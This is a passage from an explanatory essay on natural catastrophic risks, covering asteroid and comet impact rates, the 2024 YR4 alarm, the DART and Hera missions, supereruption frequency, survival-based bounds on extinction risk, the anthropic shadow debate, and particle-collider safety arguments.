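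The estimates for large asteroids agree well with other evidence. When Nesvorný and colleagues calculated how many lunar craters their impact rates would produce, the result fell roughly between two standard crater counts. Nugent and colleagues instead simulated five million asteroids for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which implies an impact by an asteroid over 140 m about every 11,000 years. Three hits give only an imprecise estimate, but it is within a factor of two of the 20,000 years in the table. The astronomer Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate of one every 22,000 years is closer to the table's figure. Nugent and colleagues argue that if the estimates had been missing a large population on unusual orbits, surveys would have changed them more.

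Estimates for the smallest asteroids are less certain. Observations of fireballs in the atmosphere imply that a 10 m object arrives about every ten years, four times as often as the model predicts. The 96% is also hard to reconcile with the catalogue, which lists 878 asteroids over 1 km. That is more than the 830 that Nesvorný and colleagues estimate exist, though within their margin of error of 60. Some of the 878 are probably slightly smaller than 1 km. Astronomers usually infer size from brightness, and revised measurements removed 49 objects from the list of the brightest asteroids within five months in 2022 and 2023.

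### What finding an asteroid changes

Asteroids over 1 km across hit the Earth about once every 640,000 years on average, so someone who knows nothing about any particular asteroid can reasonably put the chance of a hit in a given century at about 1 in 6,400. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid and calculated that it will miss the Earth for the next hundred years, its share of that risk falls to almost zero, even though its orbit hasn't changed. If they have found 96% of these asteroids and none is on a collision course, only 4% of the original risk remains, or about 1 in 160,000 for the century, assuming the undiscovered asteroids are no more likely to hit than the known ones.

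In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets over the next century at about 1 in a million. This is lower than 1 in 160,000 because humanity would probably recover from most impacts near the 1 km threshold.

Long-period comets are harder to rule out than asteroids. They take thousands or millions of years to complete an orbit and spend nearly all of that time far beyond the planets, where they are too faint to detect. Astronomers typically discover one only months or a few years before it reaches the inner solar system, so they cannot catalogue future threats. Comets also tend to arrive faster. At 50 km a second, a comet carries about six times as much energy per kilogram as an asteroid at 20 km a second. Comets cause only a small share of impacts, but their share of the remaining risk grows as astronomers rule out more asteroids.

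Most of the remaining work on asteroids concerns those between 140 m and 1 km. The US Congress instructed NASA to find 90% of all near-Earth objects over 140 m by 2020, but NASA missed that target by a wide margin. Its next instrument for the task is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect asteroids too dark for ordinary surveys. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives a planned launch date of no earlier than September 2027. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expects the catalogue to be about 76% complete at 140 m after the telescope's five-year survey. According to *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024), the telescope should find over 90% of asteroids a few hundred metres across but only a small share of those around 50 m.

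The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, will help search for asteroids from the ground by repeatedly photographing the southern sky for ten years. In May 2026, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues still listed it as an upcoming facility in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, and expected it and NEO Surveyor to find many more small asteroids.

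### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid with a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Later measurements showed it was about 60 m across. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, an impact could have caused severe blast damage up to 80 km away. That would be a disaster for a city but would not threaten humanity as a whole. Astronomers would calculate the chance of a much larger impact in the same way.

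| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The peak of 3.1% was the highest impact probability NASA had recorded for an object of this size or larger. The European Space Agency (ESA) calculated a peak of 2.8%. The previous record was 2.7%, which the much larger asteroid Apophis briefly reached in 2004. Apophis will pass safely about 32,000 km above the Earth in April 2029.

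ESA (2025) explained the rise while it was still happening. Astronomers knew only that in 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere in a long, narrow region that included the Earth. Suppose the region is a line a million kilometres long, with every position equally likely. The Earth is 12,756 km wide, so it covers 1.3% of the line. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.2%. If later observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

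On 6 February, when the estimated impact probability was 1.8%, ESA already expected it to rise further and then fall. This is consistent with the estimate being sound, because sound estimates this low should produce many false alarms. If 3% estimates are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids given one will miss, and the probability for the other three will keep climbing towards 100%.

The alarm also tested the international response. The probability of impact had passed 1%, the threshold for a warning, so the United Nations notified all its member states for the first time since it adopted the procedure in 2015. A group of 20 space agencies met to consider a deflection mission and decided it was too early to plan one.

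By the time astronomers had ruled out an impact on Earth, the asteroid was becoming too faint for ground-based telescopes and still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. They expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again. In February 2026, however, de Wit and colleagues observed it with the James Webb Space Telescope and made the prediction for 2032 about 32 times more precise. They found that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, and they also ruled out any impact on Earth for the next hundred years.

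De Wit and colleagues expect this problem to become more common. New telescopes will discover many small asteroids that fade from view before anyone can work out their orbits precisely, so follow-up observations will be scarce. There may well be more alarms like this one, even though the risk of an impact has not changed.

### The DART test

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was the first attempt to change an asteroid's path. The target, Dimorphos, is about 151 m across and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. Neither threatens the Earth. Astronomers could measure a small change in Dimorphos's speed within weeks by timing its short orbits from the ground, whereas such a change in an asteroid orbiting only the Sun could take years to measure.

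The DART spacecraft had a mass of 580 kg and struck at about 6.1 km a second on 26 September 2022, according to TecnoAndroid's *Sonda Hera vola a rettangoli attorno agli asteroidi di DART*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that the collision shortened the asteroid's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes, much more than predicted. The asteroid's speed along its path changed by 2.6 mm a second.

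The spacecraft's momentum explains only part of that change. The collision also blasted rock off the surface, and the recoil pushed the asteroid further. Calculating how much the recoil added requires the asteroid's mass, which nobody had measured. If its density is 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre, its mass is about 4.3 billion kg. The spacecraft's momentum alone would then have changed the asteroid's speed by about 0.8 mm a second, so the recoil made the total push about three times as strong. If the density is 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre, the total push was about twice the spacecraft's momentum.

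ESA sent the Hera spacecraft to settle such questions, and the mission team presented its first close-up images on 25 November 2026. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes a crater that spans the full width of Dimorphos and has flattened one face. The rest of the surface looks much as it did before the collision. Dimorphos is now tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are orbiting the two asteroids. According to The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026), mission scientist Michael Kueppers told Reuters he was surprised to see such a huge crater while the far side was unchanged.

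The mission team has not yet measured the asteroid's mass. It plans to release two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will use radar to examine an asteroid's interior for the first time. The results should improve predictions for other asteroids, but a solid rock or a piece of metal could respond quite differently from a loose, boulder-covered body like Dimorphos.

### How hard a push it takes

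Suppose an asteroid is heading for the centre of the Earth, and people want to shift it by one Earth radius, or 6,378 km, so that it just misses. If they have ten years, which is about 316 million seconds, the change in speed they need is

6,378,000 m ÷ 316,000,000 s ≈ 0.02 m/s

With ten years' warning, deflecting an asteroid away from Earth requires changing its speed by about 2 cm a second. With only one year's warning, the change has to be 20 cm a second. With a hundred years, 2 mm a second is enough, which is less than DART achieved.

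The calculation treats the asteroid as drifting steadily away from its old path in a straight line. On a real orbit, a push along the direction of travel also changes how long each trip around the Sun takes, and the gap grows about three times as fast. DART showed the same effect on a small scale, changing the speed of Dimorphos by about 1.5% but the time it takes to complete an orbit by 4.6%. Over ten years, a push of about 7 mm a second might therefore be enough. However, the Earth's gravity pulls passing objects inwards, so a real mission would have to aim for a wider miss.

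An asteroid's size affects how hard it is to deflect even more than the warning time does. Changing the speed of an asteroid like Dimorphos by 2 cm a second would take about eight spacecraft like DART. An asteroid 1 km across has about 290 times the mass, so the same change would take more than 2,000. Heavier and faster spacecraft would reduce the number, and nuclear explosives could deliver a much stronger push, although nobody has tested them on an asteroid. No existing method would be likely to work against a 10 km comet discovered a year before impact. The best defence is therefore to find asteroids decades in advance, when even a weak push can be enough.

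### The deflection dilemma

In *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that people who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Because large natural impacts are extremely rare and destructive political leaders are not, they thought misuse might be the greater danger. They supported searching for asteroids but opposed building a deflection system before anyone had found a real threat.

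If gravity is ignored, asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre about a hundred times as often as they hit it, because the target area grows with the square of the distance. Someone who could shift asteroids' paths by that distance would therefore have about a hundred potential weapons for every asteroid that needed deflecting.

Defenders of deflection reply that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. An attacker would have to wait years for it to arrive, and in that time astronomers could notice the changed orbit and other countries could try to push it back. Steering an asteroid onto a particular country also takes far more precision than making it miss the whole planet. Nuclear missiles would destroy an enemy more quickly and reliably. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would use an asteroid in an ordinary war, but they apply less to someone who wanted to kill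 everyone and did not care where it landed.

Technology like DART would be of little use to someone trying to cause an impact, because redirecting a 1 km asteroid even slightly would take thousands of spacecraft. A standing system of nuclear deflectors would be more worrying. The natural risk from undiscovered asteroids of that size is only about 1 in 160,000 per century, so a system that created even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a deliberate impact over the same period would add more risk than it could remove. Sagan and Ostro's advice to search first remains sound for large asteroids, because a survey would probably give enough warning to build a deflector if one were needed. It offers little protection against long-period comets, which might be discovered too late to build and launch a mission.

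## Supervolcanic eruptions and the total risk from nature

Very large volcanic eruptions can dim the sun worldwide, much as a large asteroid impact would, and they happen far more often. In *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, the volcanologists Cassidy and Mani note that Ord and others rate volcanoes as the greatest natural threat, about 100 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets combined. That puts the existential risk from volcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, almost all of the natural risk in Ord's table. The evidence is patchy on how often these eruptions happen and how many people one would kill. Humanity's long survival is separate evidence that limits how high the total natural risk can be.

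### How an eruption cools the whole planet

Volcanologists can compare eruptions by the mass of material they throw out. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, use the scale

magnitude = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7

Each whole step in eruption magnitude means ten times as much erupted material. A supereruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it ejects at least a trillion tonnes of material. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, reached about magnitude 7.

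Hot ash and gas kill people near the volcano, and falling ash can ruin crops across a whole region. The worldwide harm comes mainly from sulphur. A powerful eruption carries sulphurous gases into the stratosphere, where they form fine sulphate particles that reflect sunlight. The particles stay up for years because rain forms lower down and cannot wash them out. *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism during the last glacial* (Lin, Svensson and colleagues, 2022) describes a cooling of several degrees that lasts several years and affects one hemisphere or the whole globe.

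Tambora's eruption killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and lowered global temperatures by about a degree, according to the University of Cambridge. Crops failed in many countries, and famine, violent uprisings and epidemics followed. The world now has eight times as many people and more than forty times as much trade as it did then. Trade could spread the shock of a similar eruption, although it would also let countries with spare food send it to those that need it.

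A supereruption would probably cool the Earth less than ten times as much as Tambora did. Lin and colleagues estimate that the Oruanui supereruption in New Zealand, about 25,300 years ago, reduced the energy reaching the Earth by 13.2 watts per square metre, only about twice Tambora's effect. A supereruption can have less effect than its size suggests because some magmas contain less sulphur than others, and because sulphate particles in a dense cloud merge, grow heavier and fall out sooner. Even so, twice Tambora's effect could ruin harvests on several continents for years in a row. Survival would then depend largely on food stocks and emergency foods, as it would after a large asteroid impact.

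### Estimating the rate from rock and ice

No scientist has observed a supereruption, so estimates of their frequency come from the deposits of past ones. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004), in *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, counted 42 in the past 36 million years, an average of one every 860,000 years. The true rate must be higher, because the count misses eruptions whose deposits have eroded, been buried under younger rock or been folded into mountain belts.

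Rougier and colleagues used a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years and tried to correct two faults in it, one of which was rounding. The compilers had taken the sizes of 163 eruptions from an older scale that uses only whole numbers, so an eruption entered as 6.0 could have been as large as 6.9. This makes large eruptions look rarer than they are. Volcanologists also seem to round their own estimates to the nearest whole number, so Rougier and colleagues grouped the eruptions into bands centred on whole numbers, such as 6.5 to 7.5.

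The database was also missing eruptions. It contains fewer small eruptions the further back it goes, which suggests gaps in the record if volcanoes have always erupted at about the same rate. For most sizes, Rougier and colleagues therefore used only the recent period in which the list looked complete, usually about the last 2,000 years. They could not do this for the largest eruptions because these are too rare. In the whole 100,000 years, they found only four between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, about a third of the number predicted by the trend among smaller eruptions. They suspect that up to eight more have yet to be identified.

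Four eruptions are too few to give a precise rate, even if none are missing. Four could occasionally occur in 100,000 years whether the long-run average for that period were one or ten. To get a better estimate, Rougier and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through eruptions of all sizes, which gave an average of one supereruption every 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. This estimate assumes that the largest eruptions follow the same pattern as smaller ones. If supereruptions have a different mechanism, the many smaller eruptions are weak evidence of how often they occur.

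The polar ice sheets hold a separate record, because sulphate from large eruptions settles on them and new snow buries it. Lin and colleagues examined three ice cores from Greenland and three from Antarctica, covering the period from 60,000 to 9,000 years ago. They could not match the layers at the two poles for about 8,000 of those years, so their count covers some 43,000 years. They identified 85 eruptions that left sulphate at both poles. Of these, 69 released more sulphur than Tambora, an average of one every 625 years, and three had at least as strong an effect on the climate as Oruanui, an average of one every 14,000 years.

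| Evidence | Average time between eruptions like Tambora or larger | Average time between supereruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues, deposits | – | 45,000–714,000 years |
| Rougier and colleagues, deposits | 1,200 years (680–2,100) | 17,000 years (5,200–48,000) |
| Lin and colleagues, sulphate in ice | 625 years | 14,000 years |

The two recent estimates for supereruptions agree well, but a count of three is even less precise than a count of four. On its own, it is compatible with anything from about one every 5,000 years to one every 70,000. The ice cores also measure sulphur rather than mass, so a sulphur-rich eruption of magnitude 6.8 could count as larger than Tambora. Measurements also vary a lot between cores. One unidentified eruption about 45,600 years ago left four times as much sulphate in one Greenland core as in another. However, the rate of eruptions in the ice stays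 fairly constant over time, which supports Rougier and colleagues by suggesting that older eruptions seem scarce in the geological database because evidence is missing.

If eruptions like Tambora happen once every 625 years on average, the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 6. Nautilus' *Are we ready for the next massive volcano* says the world is "due for" one this century, which is misleading because the odds are about five to one against it. If supereruptions happen once every 17,000 years, the chance of one in a given century is about 1 in 170, and Ord's 1 in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe would mean that about one supereruption in 60 causes such a catastrophe. If they happen only once every 714,000 years, Mason and colleagues' longest interval, about 70% of them would have to. If supereruptions are as common as the newer studies indicate, humanity would probably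 not be here unless most of them were survivable.

### What the Toba eruption did to humans

The eruption of the Toba volcano on Sumatra about 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years. It had a magnitude of 9.1 and threw out roughly 13 times as much material as the smallest supereruption. Some researchers argued that it caused a volcanic winter that nearly wiped out humanity. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) mentions an estimate that only about 1,000 people survived, and calls supervolcanism perhaps the one existential catastrophe that almost happened.

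Later evidence makes this much less likely. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) summarize several studies in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Some climate records from Africa show no severe volcanic winter at the time. Archaeologists found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. The DNA of most great apes also shows no population collapse, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and the orangutans on Sumatra itself.

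This evidence doesn't rule out a short disaster. The climate records show conditions averaged over decades, so they might not show a few terrible years, and a population that recovered quickly might leave few signs of its losses. But the apes are strong evidence against a near-extinction of humans, because chimpanzees and gorillas lived on the same continent as most people and had fewer ways to cope with a failing food supply.

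Toba is a less useful guide to what would happen now. Small groups of hunter-gatherers could move and change what they ate. Billions of people today depend on a few crops, but they also have grain stores, transport and science. No supereruption has happened since farming began.

### Monitoring volcanoes and cooling magma

Rising magma usually causes small earthquakes, makes the ground swell and releases gas. Instruments can detect these signs before an eruption, but coverage is poor. The University of Cambridge reports that only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer near them, and that only a third of the resulting data has reached the global database of volcanic unrest. Volcanologists have asked for a dedicated monitoring satellite for more than twenty years. Dozens of dangerous volcanoes may also be unidentified, because researchers have located only a handful of the 97 largest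 eruptions of the past 60,000 years. Mani and Cassidy want more drilling into lake beds and the sea floor to find them, especially in Southeast Asia.

A warning can save people who live nearby and might give governments time to build up food reserves, but it cannot stop an eruption or the cooling that follows. A false alarm would be expensive and could make people ignore the next warning, but monitoring does not make an eruption more likely. Mani contrasts the neglect of volcanoes with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent each year on asteroid threats. She compares a giant eruption to the impact of a 1 km asteroid, which she says would have similar effects on the climate and is hundreds of times less likely. That is a good argument for spending more on volcanoes, though Tambora's effects suggest that many magnitude 7 eruptions would be milder than such an impact.

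Preventing an eruption is a far more speculative idea. Engineers could in principle drill into the hot rock around a magma chamber, pump water through it and carry away heat until some of the magma solidified. They might even sell the heat as electricity. The difficulty is the amount of heat involved. Rougier and colleagues cite estimates that there are less than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock under Yellowstone, in the United States. That much magma has a mass of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and each kilogram gives off roughly 300,000 joules as it solidifies:

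2.5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 300,000 J/kg ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁰ J

This is more energy than the world uses in a year. A plant that removed a billion joules a second would take about 24,000 years, and twenty such plants would take 1,200, even if no new heat arrived from below. Much of the molten rock is also scattered through a mush of crystals, so engineers would struggle to tell which parts could erupt.

Cooling a chamber could also backfire. As magma crystallizes, its dissolved gas concentrates in the remaining liquid and can form bubbles that raise the pressure. Drilling might fracture the rock that holds the magma down. In 2009 a drilling crew at Krafla in Iceland accidentally struck magma without setting off an eruption, but one small encounter is weak evidence about a chamber large enough for a supereruption. Techniques for disturbing magma could also help someone cause an eruption deliberately, much as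 asteroid deflection could help someone cause an impact.

Mani and Cassidy call for research into manipulating magma and countering the sulphate particles after an eruption. For both ideas, researchers are still deciding what to study. A method for countering the particles would have to be ready before an eruption, because most of the cooling happens in the first few years. A miscalculation could also disturb the climate further. For now, better monitoring and food reserves would do more good with much less danger.

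### What 200,000 years of survival shows

Adding up the risks from volcanoes, asteroids and other known hazards would miss any natural danger that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from all natural causes together is *m* a year, and stays constant, then

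chance of surviving 200,000 years = exp(−200,000*m*)

If the annual risk *m* were 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be exp(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, so a risk that high is very hard to believe. For the chance of survival to be at least 10%, *m* must be below about 1 in 87,000, and for it to be at least one in a million, *m* must be below about 1 in 14,000.

A longer record of survival gives a stricter limit. A fossil from Morocco suggests that modern humans have existed for about 315,000 years, and the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, goes back about two million years.

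| Starting point | Years of survival | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of survival | Annual risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

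These are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true risk could be far lower. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 per century, and 1 in 870,000 is about 1 in 8,700. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks is just within the stricter limit. Both limits apply to the average risk over the whole period, so the risk need not have been constant.

The limit of 1 in 87,000 a year also applies to the risk from supereruptions. At one every 17,000 years, about twelve would have happened in the past 200,000 years. If each had a 20% chance of wiping out humanity, the risk from supereruptions alone would reach the limit. The two-million-year record implies a chance below about 2% per eruption. That record is a looser comparison, since it covers several species and earlier humans lived differently, but even 200,000 years is enough to show that most supereruptions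 do not cause extinction.

### The anthropic shadow

People cannot find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. The resulting bias in the evidence is called an observer selection effect. Ćirković and colleagues call the unobservable part of history the "anthropic shadow" and argue that it leads people to underestimate the deadliest hazards.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an eruption like Toba that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and a 10% chance of leaving survivors if it does. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the eruption would happen on 500 and leave survivors on 50 of those. Observers would therefore exist on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 9%, would have the eruption in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times that share. If the eruption always killed everyone, no observers would find one in their past, however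 often it happened. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly cause extinction. They think evidence from elsewhere, such as observations of other stars and galaxies, reduces the bias, but the estimates for supereruptions rely on traces left on Earth.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this ignores the evidence from survival itself. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 50% or 9%, and life again survives one eruption in ten. Over 20 periods, life's chance of surviving is about 1 in 156,000 if eruptions are common and 18% if they are rare. Our survival is therefore strong evidence that they are rare. Counting this evidence lowers the estimate by exactly as much as the anthropic shadow would raise it.

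The algebra shows why. Let *p* be the chance of an eruption in each period and *q* the chance that life survives one. The chance that *n* periods contain *k* eruptions, all of which life survives, is proportional to

*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *q*ᵏ

The final term is the same for every value of *p*, so it cannot make one value more believable than another. The best estimate of *p* is still *k*/*n*, the observed frequency. Ćirković and colleagues' formula for a series of disasters has the same form, so it is difficult to see why their correction would be needed. A comment on the forum post *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes a similar objection with coin tosses.

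Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history. Her existence does not depend on human survival, so nobody would tell her to correct for an anthropic shadow. She and a human scientist have the same evidence about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions. He acknowledges that the full argument depends on disputed questions about what people should infer from their own existence.

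The survival limit holds up fairly well even if the bias is real. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the possibility that a species needs time to develop science before it can study its own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias weakens their limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. With the strongest bias in this model, the limit of 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 53,000. The effect is small because, if extinction usually came quickly, the few species that developed science would do so unusually early and look back on a short history, whereas humans look back on a long one.

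The limit fails only if science almost always takes about 200,000 years to develop. In that case, every species able to ask about its extinction risk would have a long history, even if extinction were common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid schedule implausible because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas argues that even a fixed schedule would not matter, because humanity would still have had to survive all those years, which would have been unlikely if the risk were high.

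Other species provide a check that mostly avoids this dispute, because their survival has little to do with whether humans exist to study them. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance that a typical species dies out in a given year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median lifespan of human species and their close relatives is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. These figures are compatible with the limit of 1 in 87,000. Modern humans may well be safer than most mammals, since they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat many kinds of food.

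### Why the limit does not cover new technology

The survival limit applies only to dangers that have not grown over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the first 199,900 years of survival contain no information about them. Applying the same formula to 81 years shows only that the annual risk of extinction from nuclear weapons is probably below 1 in 35, which would still allow a risk of up to 94% per century. The formula cannot be applied to a technology that does not exist yet, because it has no record.

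Human activity can also make a natural danger worse, as air travel does with diseases. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the limit is still of some use in such cases. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have made them at least 14 times more dangerous, or at least 870 times under the strictest limit.

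The limit also covers only extinction, not a permanent collapse of civilization, because civilization did not exist for nearly all of the past 200,000 years. Humanity's survival is good evidence that some people would live through the next supereruption, but very weak evidence about whether they could rebuild civilization.

The doomsday argument would give an estimate of extinction risk that covers new dangers as well, because it uses only the number of people born so far. The best-known objection is that similar reasoning can cancel its conclusion. Suppose humanity will eventually number either 200 billion people or 200 trillion. Being among the first 100 billion is a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion. But if the total is 200 trillion, there are also a thousand times as many chances to be one of those people, and anyone who counts this as evidence for the larger total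 is left with the odds they started with. Simpson replies that a universe could contain many people because it has many small civilizations, so favoring populous universes gives no reason to expect a long future for humanity. He therefore stands by his estimate of 0.2% a year. He assumes that humans are a typical sample of all the observers in the universe, which nobody can check without knowing of any others. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, considers the original argument crucially flawed, but he thinks the flaw doesn't affect a related version based on how unlikely it is that people today are among the most important who will ever live.

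## Particle collider accidents, and how small a probability is small enough

Humanity's long survival is little evidence that a new technology is safe. Particle colliders, which smash subatomic particles together at nearly the speed of light, are a partial exception, because similar collisions have been happening in nature for billions of years. People worried about a disaster in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and again in 2008, before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Physicists have strong arguments that neither machine could destroy the Earth, but the chance that those arguments contain a mistake may be larger than the risk that remains if they are correct. It is also unclear how small a risk would be acceptable when everyone's life is at stake.

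### Vacuum decay, strangelets and black holes

Brookhaven asked four outside physicists to review the dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999) covers three possible disasters, one of which is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, much as a lake in a mountain valley is not at sea level. If a collision pushed a tiny region into a lower state, a bubble of the new vacuum would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

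Another possible disaster involves strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary atomic nuclei. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists what this disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be stable, and small pieces of it would have to be long-lived and negatively charged, because nuclei are positively charged and would repel a positive piece. The collider would have to make such a piece, which would then have to survive slowing down and fuse with one nucleus after another until it consumed the Earth. Physicists generally find the arguments against long-lived negative strangelets convincing. Collisions are also a poor way to make strangelets. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the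 process to producing an ice cube in a furnace, because the debris at RHIC reaches about 1.6 trillion degrees and a strangelet would break up at some tens of billions.

The LHC raised more concern about black holes. Each of its collisions releases about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, which is far too little to make a black hole under Einstein's theory of gravity. Some theories add extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity much stronger at very short distances and might allow microscopic black holes to form. Such a black hole should evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Nearly all physicists expect this radiation to exist, but nobody has detected it directly.

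### Cosmic rays as natural experiments

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Earth with more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has a larger surface.

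The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because the particles produced move at different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary atom, the particles it creates keep moving very fast and may pass through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. This difference doesn't affect the risk of vacuum decay, since a bubble would expand either way, but it matters for strangelets and black holes.

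For black holes, Ellis and colleagues fill the gap with evidence from other stars. The Earth or the Sun would stop a fast, electrically charged black hole. A neutral one could pass through both, but not through a white dwarf or a neutron star, the dense remains of dead stars. Black holes able to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime would destroy these stars quickly, yet astronomers see many very old ones. For strangelets, physicists point to the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its iron-rich surface from heavy cosmic rays. Because fast strangelets might break up in the lunar rock, a separate argument uses collisions in open space. Strangelets made there would drift into newly forming stars and cause far more stellar explosions than astronomers observe.

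The argument weakens as colliders grow. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, studied a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, deliberately assuming that black holes never evaporate. White dwarfs still rule out charged black holes, but they rule out neutral ones only in some versions of the extra-dimension theories. In the other versions, a trapped black hole would take at least 100,000 years to consume the Earth, so decades of uneventful running would be no evidence against this danger.

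Vacuum decay now has a theoretical argument as well. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, finds that starting a bubble would take about 1,000 Higgs bosons packed together, and that the chance that a collision between two particles produces them falls exponentially with the number needed.

### Survivor bias and the age of the Earth

The Earth's survival may not show that such disasters are rare, because of an observer selection effect: people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) imagine that vacuum decay destroys a typical region of space every 10,000 years and that the Earth has been extremely lucky. People on Earth would see nothing unusual, not even the destruction of other regions, because a bubble of vacuum decay would arrive at the same moment as the light from its edge.

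For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom look at objects that could have been destroyed without killing anyone on Earth. The other planets in the solar system have survived for 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old.

For vacuum decay they use the date at which the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed much earlier. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions would last long enough to produce late planets, and almost all observers would live on early ones. Let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time *t*, and τ the average time between catastrophes in one place. The share of observers whose planet formed at time *t* is then proportional to

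*f*(*t*) × exp(−*t*/τ)

If τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth, and if it were 1.1 billion years, only 0.1% would. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once per billion years. The Brookhaven review suggested that natural processes would trigger such catastrophes at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, so the risk from colliders is below 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year.

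This bound depends on a model of when planets formed, though Tegmark and Bostrom think a better model would change it only modestly. It covers only experiments whose conditions also occur in nature. If Thomas is right that survival is sound evidence, the original argument needed no correction and the new bound is more cautious than necessary.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

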